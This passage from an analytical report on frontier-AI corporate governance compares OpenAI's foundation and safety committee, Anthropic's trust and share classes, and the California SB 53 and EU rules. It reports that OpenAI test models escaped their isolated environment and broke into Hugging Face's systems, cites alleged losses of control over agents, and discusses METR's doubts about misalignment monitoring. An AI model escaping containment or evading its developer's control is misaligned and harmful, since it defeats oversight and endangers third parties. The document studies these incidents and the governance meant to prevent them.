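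One remedy the chapter considers is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. But someone would have to measure safety, and share awards usually pay out after about three years, which may be long before a danger appears. The company could also sell bonds that it need not repay if it keeps to its social mission, and use the money to pay staff and suppliers in cash. But too few investors would buy these bonds to fund a frontier developer.

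### The problem for stakeholder codes

Employees and suppliers are stakeholders under every code in the earlier sections. Section 172 lists both groups' interests, and the UK Code sets out ways for boards to hear from the workforce. If OpenAI's directors had followed the UK Code in November 2023, they would have consulted the staff and found that about nine in ten supported Altman, as did the company's most important supplier. The public, which would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe, had no comparable way to be heard.

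The codes treat employees' interests as different from shareholders' interests, but paying employees in shares removes much of the difference. A code could instruct directors to count what employees stand to lose as workers and as members of the public, and to ignore what they stand to gain as shareholders. None of the codes described so far makes this distinction, which would also be hard to apply because employees rarely explain which of their interests they are defending.

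Employees also warn boards about danger, so ignoring them would be a mistake. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its researchers had raised security concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (2026).

Fried and Reiter draw a different lesson from 2023. They agree that guardians of a mission may do too little, but think they may also do too much, because they answer to nobody and don't share the investors' losses. OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out the investors, and some of the researchers with the strongest reputations for caution later left to start competing companies. OpenAI may have become less safe as a result. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at Ben & Jerry's, where the independent directors tried to end sales in Israel and its controlled territories in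 2021. Unilever responded by giving the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell there.

In both cases the guardians lost to people with more practical power, though two cases are not much evidence. Fried and Reiter expect future companies to copy Anthropic, whose investors can remove the mission's guardians by a large enough majority. This power would protect investors from a reckless board, but they could also use it against a board that refused a profitable but dangerous release.

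### What Delaware requires of a public benefit corporation

In late 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more traditional business without caps on profits, according to The Fletcher School. OpenAI chose to become a public benefit corporation (PBC).

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the directors of a PBC to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. This duty resembles King V's stakeholder-inclusive approach but is legally binding. Unlike section 172, it does not treat the other interests as a means to the shareholders' benefit. However, the statute does not specify how much weight each interest should get, and a director satisfies the duty with any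 decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself count as a conflict.

In the release example, a PBC's directors could release the model if they had studied the risk and thought the benefits justified it. They could also hold it back, and shareholders would be unlikely to win a lawsuit over the lost profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that some scholars consider the PBC form nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already gives ordinary directors much of this freedom.

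People the company might harm cannot enforce the balance, because directors owe them no duty under the statute. Only shareholders can sue over it, and they need at least 2% of the shares between them. At a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. OpenAI is not listed, and investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, so 2% would cost about $17 billion. If OpenAI listed, a foundation concerned about AI safety could afford the $2 million stake, but it would still have to prove that no sensible person would have approved the decision.

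Outsiders learn little under the statute. A PBC must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it need not publish the report or have anyone check it. The board also chooses the standards it uses to measure its own success.

### What the attorneys general obtained

An ordinary PBC would therefore have been much weaker than OpenAI's old structure. In December 2024, OpenAI first proposed a typical PBC and a separate nonprofit that would fund good causes, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the conversion. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge this plan because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI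 recapitalization* (2025).

After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The restructuring went ahead that October, on conditions that OpenAI had agreed with each state. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of them in detail:

- **Directors:** the foundation alone appoints the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can remove them.
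- **The mission rule:** on safety and security issues, those directors consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".
- **The safety committee:** the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- **The committee's chair:** Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, does not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
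- **Reporting:** the company publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff are available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter.

The foundation must give the California attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission or give up its sole right to appoint directors. The agreement does not give the attorney general a veto, but a court in San Francisco can settle disputes about it, and neither party can end it alone.

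| | Delaware's PBC law | OpenAI's additional rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Directors of every Delaware PBC | The foundation and the directors of OpenAI Group |
| What must the board do? | Balance three interests | Consider only the mission on safety and security |
| What do outsiders learn? | Nothing, unless the company chooses to publish its report | A public report at least once a year |
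| Who can enforce? | Shareholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million of them if the company is listed | The foundation and two attorneys general |

The foundation's control does not depend on its ownership stake, which was 26% after the restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, according to Fortune (2026). The attorneys general did not keep the cap on profits, however, so there is now no limit on what investors can gain from a successful release.

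### The release decision under the mission rule

In the first section, $6 billion of extra benefit to users was enough for a stakeholder-inclusive board to release the model. OpenAI's directors would have to leave out the company's $5 billion gain, because it belongs to the shareholders. The expected harm of $10 billion would then exceed the benefit to users by $4 billion, so the directors should not release the model as it stands.

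The $1 billion of extra safeguards would cut the expected harm to $2 billion. The directors could not use the cost to shareholders as a reason to reject them. With the safeguards in place, the benefit to users would exceed the harm. On these figures, the mission rule is stricter than any code in the earlier sections.

Directors could still consider profit as a means to the mission. A director might argue that OpenAI needs the $5 billion for safety research, or that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors. The foundation's wealth also depends on the share price. Its 26% stake would give it about $1.3 billion of the gain, which it could spend on curing diseases. A director could make any of these arguments sincerely, and it would be hard to show in court that they did not believe it.

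In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. This promise limits the argument about competitors. OpenAI has said little publicly about how it would apply it.

The board's duty also depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. If the board classed a launch date as a commercial matter, the ordinary balancing duty would apply and shareholders' interests would count again. OpenAI has published neither its interpretation of the phrase nor the contract that gives the committee its right of approval.

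### How the committee has used its power

When OpenAI announced the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Some evidence has since come from a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024, which alleged that Altman and OpenAI had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. Musk lost in May 2026, but OpenAI's directors testified at the trial.

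Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee's requests for more information had also held up other models, and Kolter said the company had not resisted. His testimony is better evidence than anything in the King V, UK or Hong Kong reports, because it shows a body with a duty to the public affecting releases. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, and a week's delay to finish some tests would cost OpenAI much less than refusing a release worth $5 billion.

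Not For Private Gain (2026) has checked OpenAI's compliance with 20 of its commitments to the attorneys general. In September, it rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three: the mission rule, the resources the company gives the foundation, and the independence of the board. The coalition campaigned against the restructuring, so it is not neutral, but it credits OpenAI where the evidence is good, including on the committee's power to delay models.

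Its most serious criticism is that the foundation's directors were mostly overseeing themselves, since nine of the ten also sat on the company's board. Kolter was the only one who did not, and OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who sat only on the foundation's board. Six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The committee's members work part-time, and the coalition found no public sign that the foundation employed anyone to help them. At the trial, Bret Taylor, the chair of both boards, described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", even though the foundation's committee can overrule the company on safety.

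### The security incident and the delayed model

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Staff had noticed suspicious activity in June but advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

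The committee's power to block releases could not have prevented this, because the models were still inside the company. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have asked for safer testing. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether staff told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

OpenAI says it has responded seriously. It announced more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring, and said that the incident had not affected its customers' data or its services. In September, it paused training of its most advanced models and then delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent at completing tasks and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised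 behaviour.

The delay is the closest real case to the refused release in the example, but it is hard to credit to the mission rule. The Associated Press attributes the decision to the researchers' concerns and does not mention the committee. OpenAI also announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when several companies were calling for a slowdown. An ordinary company that had just caused a public security incident might have done the same to protect its reputation.

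### Three dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

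Outsiders cannot determine who is right. A company with valuable secrets needs rules on what staff may share, and a board concerned about security would enforce them. But part-time committee members depend on researchers to tell them about problems, and the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Even if OpenAI acted properly, employees may now be more reluctant to raise a concern that could delay a model.

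The case also tests the scope of the mission rule. The directors could consider whether a safety researcher's disclosures might hurt the share price if dismissing the researcher is a personnel matter, but not if it is a safety issue.

### California's lawsuit

California attorney general Rob Bonta sued both the foundation and the company on 16 November. He later wrote that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). If a court agreed, it would be hard to argue that the directors had followed the mission rule.

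Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta's claims rely on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Both also apply to ordinary businesses, so Bonta could have sued over the incident even if OpenAI had no public mission. The 2025 agreement may still have helped by giving Bonta's office regular meetings with OpenAI's managers.

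Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during tests, but had made only 27 of these cases public. He also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety (Associated Press' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). If the figures are right, the public had heard about no more than a third of these failures. An annual public report would not necessarily correct this, because OpenAI decides what goes in it.

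Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. The suit also seeks any profits from those practices and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would come to at least $265,000. If it instead counted each person it found OpenAI had misled, the total could be far larger. The requested orders matter more than the money because they could change how OpenAI tests its models. Bonta sued about four months after the incident, whereas a complaint under the OECD Guidelines takes 29 months on average, but the court has not yet ruled.

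### SoftBank

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor that held about 11% of OpenAI in early 2026, is listed in Tokyo and reports under Japan's comply-or-explain governance code. Under the code, boards should cooperate with stakeholders such as employees, customers and local communities. The code covers SoftBank's own governance, so OpenAI does not have to report under it. Similarly, Naspers reports under King V, but this does not require Tencent to do so.

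In the release example, SoftBank would get about $495 million of the company's expected gain of $4.5 billion. If SoftBank's board considered only how OpenAI's risks affected SoftBank, it would count the possible loss of its stake and leave out nearly all of the $10 trillion.

SoftBank has used its influence over OpenAI's structure, but not to encourage caution. It made part of its 2025 investment conditional on the restructuring, and could have cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had kept its cap on profits. SoftBank also owns enough shares to sue OpenAI's directors for failing to balance the public's interests against SoftBank's, but it would have to pay for a lawsuit that might reduce the value of its shares.

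## Anthropic: a mission trust, founder control and a stock market listing

Anthropic has been a business from the start, unlike OpenAI, which has a foundation overseeing its mission because it began as a nonprofit. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and later chose to let a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect most of the directors. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, seven of the founders also took control of most other shareholder votes.

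### The trustees and their directors

The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic intends them to have no financial stake in the company. Its founders helped choose the first trustees, which the legal scholar Kevin Frazier thinks could either preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes him calling the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

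Four of the five seats were filled when Anthropic filed to go public in October. Lichtenberg lists the trustees as Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic says it also wants expertise in AI safety, but none of the four has made a career in it. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

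The trust can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company, but if they think a model is too dangerous, they have to rely on the directors they elect to stop it.

An empty board seat therefore matters a great deal. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), describes the board in early October. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but had not replaced Jay Kreps, who resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the company's certificate at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he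 had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei would have decided if the board had split three against three over a release.

The trust must also get advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This gives its directors a chance to object.

Few people can take the trustees to court. The trust serves a purpose and has no named beneficiaries. Its agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. Stockholders are more likely to sue trustees who cost them money than trustees who do nothing. The public cannot sue, and because the trust isn't a charity, no attorney general supervises it, whereas two supervise OpenAI's foundation.

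### What the listing changed

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. The table combines the company's filing with Lichtenberg's account of it.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose | No |
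| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

Class F is a single share, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote it, so any four are enough, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the founders' company.

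This arrangement protects Anthropic from the bidder in Hart and Zingales's theory of amoral drift, because nobody can buy the company against the founders' wishes. It also separates the founders' power from their wealth. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, roughly 1.4% of the company, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic briefly passed on its first day of trading, the release in the first section's example would gain the company $3 billion on average. A founder's part of that gain would be about $43 million now, or about $9 million after the donations.

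Investors still have some influence because Anthropic needs their money. It raised $81.3 billion in the offering and another $26 billion in a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Mowshowitz puts its cash before the offering at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The existing cash and the new money together would cover less than a third of those commitments, so the rest must come from future revenue or new investors. The founders can ignore a shareholder vote, but a low share price would make it harder to pay for the next model.

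### Whether stockholders can still end the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained the right to elect more directors. Anthropic did not publish the percentages.

In early October 2026, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation contained no power to dissolve the trust. It allowed the trust's special stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. The LessWrong post inferred that this power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

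The trustees can still be overruled after the listing, but no longer by public investors alone. The trust's power does not expire, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees would presumably vote through their Class E stock, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described a month earlier as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. According to the filing, holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote.

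In 2023, OpenAI's staff prevailed over the directors by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote, so they might be able to prevail without such a threat. Many of them also own ordinary shares, which gives them the same mixed motives as OpenAI's staff.

### The argument from Ben & Jerry's

The failsafe is central to the argument that Fried and Reiter made in May 2026, before the filing. They call the people who protect a company's mission against its investors "guardians". The argument runs as follows:

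1. A company raises money from investors who want profit, then lets guardians decide how much profit to give up for the sake of society.
2. Nobody can measure "benefit to society" well enough to reward guardians for achieving it.
3. Investors cannot replace the guardians, and neither can society, so the guardians answer only to themselves.
4. They may therefore do too little, because resisting founders, investors and staff is unpleasant and earns them nothing.
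5. For the same reasons, they may do too much. Nothing stops them from taking a drastic step that ruins the investors.
6. The people they have harmed then fight back, and the mission can end up worse off than if the guardians had done nothing.

Fried and Reiter think the guardians will avoid drastic steps if investors can dismiss them, but accept that this also makes guardians more likely to do too little.

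Ben & Jerry's is their main example. When Unilever bought the company, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the social mission and "brand integrity". Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Several US states then sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever went to court. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights, the opposite of what the directors had wanted.

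Fried and Reiter found only three companies that fit their definition: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude Bosch and Patagonia, which have no outside investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling bodies want much the same things as investors. Two of the three companies suffered a crisis, but two cases are too few to show how often guardians fail, and Ben & Jerry's had about 20 fairly quiet years before its crisis. Investors had other reasons to be unhappy with Unilever during that crisis, including its failed bid for GSK's consumer health business, so the Ben & Jerry's directors did not necessarily cause the whole fall in Unilever's value. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

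OpenAI's board is a doubtful example of guardians who went too far for their mission. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. If that is right, the directors dismissed a chief executive they no longer trusted, as any board might, although they handled it badly.

Other scholars draw the opposite lesson. Levine Schnur and Ofir, whom Fried and Reiter quote, think the influence of public-interest directors at companies like OpenAI is "largely symbolic" because they lack shareholder support and financial leverage. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also predicts that profit will win. Both crises fit this view too, since the guardians lost each time. Stronger guardians might have kept Ben & Jerry's out of the territories they objected to, though at a greater cost to Unilever.

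The release example supports part of Fried and Reiter's case. Refusing the release costs the $500 billion company $5 billion. If the guardians handled the refusal so badly that they destroyed the company, society would lose $500 billion to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion. That would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster were above 5% and the staff did not build the same model elsewhere. But a guardian can quietly delay one model without causing a crisis, as Kolter's committee at OpenAI has done twice.

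Anthropic's listing weakens the argument's conclusion. Fried and Reiter expected investors to be able to dismiss the trust's directors, but now the founders must also agree. The founders would probably act if the trust were about to wipe out the company, but they might also act if it only obstructed their plans, even when investors had nothing to fear. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan centers on having AI improve AI, and the company will not slow down at the frontier unless the rest of the industry does. Trustees who wanted Anthropic to slow down alone would be opposing the founders, who can help remove them.

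### Who decides on a release

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its main safety policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. If they decide to release a model that might have crossed a danger threshold, they send their decision and the evidence to the board and the trust before releasing it. The board must approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust.

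So the directors and trustees should hear about a dangerous release in time to object, which none of the codes in the earlier sections ensures. But management doesn't need their approval. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the filing doesn't seem to give the decision to the board. Asked whether executives must defer to the board on a powerful but dangerous model, Frazier said, "I don't think I've seen any explicit mandate". Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, says the filing does show who can pause a release, and wants investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

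Suppose Anthropic's directors did consider the release in the first section's example, which has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they could lawfully release the model or hold it back, whereas OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the shareholders on a question of safety.

At a value of $2 trillion, Anthropic has so much to lose that spending the $1 billion on extra safeguards would raise its average result from $3 billion to $3.6 billion. A model for which no good safeguards exist is a harder case, because shareholders would still gain $3 billion on average from its release, while society would lose $5 billion. If the three other directors wanted to release it, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against release to block it.

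If they did, management could comply, or the founders could ask employees to help them overrule the trust. Neither has happened in public. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly" (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)).

### METR's review

There is better evidence about Anthropic's safety work than about its board. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, and the evaluation group METR reviewed part of one in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developer did not intend (misalignment).

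METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

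Few companies let outsiders see confidential material and then publish such an unflattering opinion of it. But METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic gets weaker as models become more capable, and Anthropic is trying to build more capable models quickly. A director would need to read the review, not just the company's conclusion that risk was low, to learn this and to know that the next release needs better evidence than the last one had.

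### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic has refused uses of its models that it thought harmful, even when refusing hurt the company. It asked the US Department of War for assurances that the department would not use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defence work.

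Courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and as of mid-November the ruling stood.

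The direct cost was modest, since Anthropic's Pentagon contract, signed in 2025, was worth up to $200 million and the company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The designation could cost far more if defence contractors avoid Claude or other customers worry about offending the government. Anthropic could not have known the total cost when it refused, so the refusal is decent evidence that its leaders will give up some profit for a principle.

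The dispute is weaker evidence about the trust. Management handled it, and nothing public suggests that the trustees or their directors compelled management to take the position it did. An ordinary board could have made the same choice to protect the company's reputation or keep its researchers. Refusing one customer's terms also costs much less than withholding a model from everyone.

Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to take up any business that companies with guardians abandon. Google did agree to let the department use its models for almost any purpose. The appeals ruling may also discourage other developers from keeping the power to block harmful uses, because the court treated that power as a reason for the government to avoid the supplier.

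### Applying the UK Code and King V

Anthropic does not report under any governance code. Like SpaceX, it is a "controlled company", so it can opt out of some of Nasdaq's rules, including the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The UK Code and King V would raise several questions that Nasdaq's rules do not.

The UK Code's independence provision is the most awkward to apply. It says at least half the board, not counting the chair, should be independent non-executive directors, and it lists representing a significant shareholder among the reasons to doubt a director's independence. The trust owns one share with no financial value, but no other shareholder has as much power over who sits on the board. The October board would have passed, with three of five, if Anthropic counted the trust's directors as independent, but might have had no independent directors if it did not. Anthropic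 would have to choose and give its reasons, and readers would learn from them how the trust's directors are supposed to relate to the trustees.

Both codes recommend an independent chair. Daniela Amodei chairs Anthropic's board and is also the company's president, a co-founder, one of the seven people behind the Class F share and the chief executive's sister. Anthropic would have to explain this departure from the codes, and could do so in a few lines about continuity and commitment to the mission, much as MiniMax did when it explained why one man held both top jobs. Applying the codes would also draw attention to the alternative of choosing a chair from among the trust's directors.

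Provision 29 of the UK Code, on material controls, would add the most. If Anthropic's board counted the monitoring of its models as a material control, it would have to declare whether the monitoring was working on 31 December. Readers could compare that declaration with METR's review, which would make a simple "yes" hard to defend. The board could avoid the comparison by choosing a vaguer control, or by counting its controls as effective as long as overall risk is low, though METR objects that low risk is weak evidence of whether the controls work.

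Under King V's Principle 10, which addresses the same problem from the public's side, the board would state whether it was satisfied that human oversight matched the risk to stakeholders. It would need more evidence to say yes with each new model, but it would not have to publish that evidence.

Anthropic goes further than the codes in one respect, because its Class E stock gives employees votes, though only on a few matters. If Anthropic relied on these votes instead of the methods in the UK Code, the Code would require it to explain why they were an effective way to hear from staff. They might not be, because a researcher worried about a failed safety test needs a way to reach the directors more than a vote on the company's structure.

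Anthropic's filing already warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which is more candid than anything in DeepMind's or MiniMax's annual reports. The public would learn a little more under King V, because the company would have to report every year on its significant effects on society, while Delaware law requires only a statement to shareholders every two years. The company would still choose the measures, and experts told the Associated Press that it already has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery", but neither code provides any that works without the board.

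The UK Code could partly fill the gap that Frazier noticed, because under it companies should publish the responsibilities of the board, its committees and the chief executive. Anthropic would have to put in writing whether the board decides on dangerous releases, but it could comply by writing that management makes those decisions.

Neither code covers the trustees or the founders' company. Both codes are written for boards, but at Anthropic much of the power lies with the people who choose the board. Anthropic would not have to explain why no trustee is a specialist in AI safety, how long a seat may stay empty, or when the founders would ask employees to help them overrule the trust. The trust could choose to report under King V, which is open to any organisation, but nobody could require it to.

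Shareholders would have little power to punish a bad explanation. As at Alphabet, the UK Code would call for a public response only if about 40% of the votes outside the founders' control went against the board, and the founders would not have to change anything even then.

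## Rules written for catastrophic AI risk, compared with governance codes

Anthropic warns investors in its filing of catastrophic risks to humanity, but the King, UK and Hong Kong codes don't mention such risks. Three newer instruments address them more directly: a California law called SB 53, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. All three also cover how a developer governs itself, so they overlap with the codes.

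### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly in numbers. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of the following:

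- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Legislators added an exemption for losses in share value, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In the release example, the law therefore excludes the $500 billion that shareholders would lose, which is the only loss a shareholder-minded board counts.

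The main duties in California's SB-53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whether or not they are publicly listed. MiniMax's revenue would be too low to meet this threshold. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report before offering a new model to others, send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The framework must cover internal governance, and the developer must follow it.

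The law mostly lets the company decide the board's role. Directors don't have to approve a release or set up a safety committee, but large developers must give their safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. Under the UK Code, by comparison, the board "regularly" reviews what staff report.

Outsiders learn about a new model at its release, perhaps a year earlier than they would from an annual report. They learn less about models that a company uses only internally. While considering *SB 53*, the California Legislature removed assessments of these models from public disclosure, so the state's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries instead. Under *SB 53*, members of the public can report incidents to the same office, but California's public records law does not give them access to the reports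 that companies file.

Legislators also narrowed several categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. A developer that loses control of a model must report it if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceived the developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. None of the losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI is known to have injured anyone, so many of them might not have been reportable.

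Only California's attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. But plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face break-in cite the law to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its models acted autonomously, according to Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

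The federal government may try to overturn state laws like this one. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge. A month later, the Department of Justice created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as large-scale harm, such as to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The chapter names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks;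 and harmful manipulation.

A company that signs the chapter decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and releases a model only if it first finds that the risk is within that level. It gives its reasons to the EU's AI Office in a report on the model. It also reports serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The Code of Practice is more specific than SB 53 about who oversees risk. A company can meet the relevant commitment by giving oversight to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. The company also puts an executive in charge of monitoring the risks, and that executive should not also run research or product development.

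By August 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code of Practice. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had refused to sign, and none of the five Chinese developers in the first section's table was on the list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

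The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer for refusing. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

### The White House Accord

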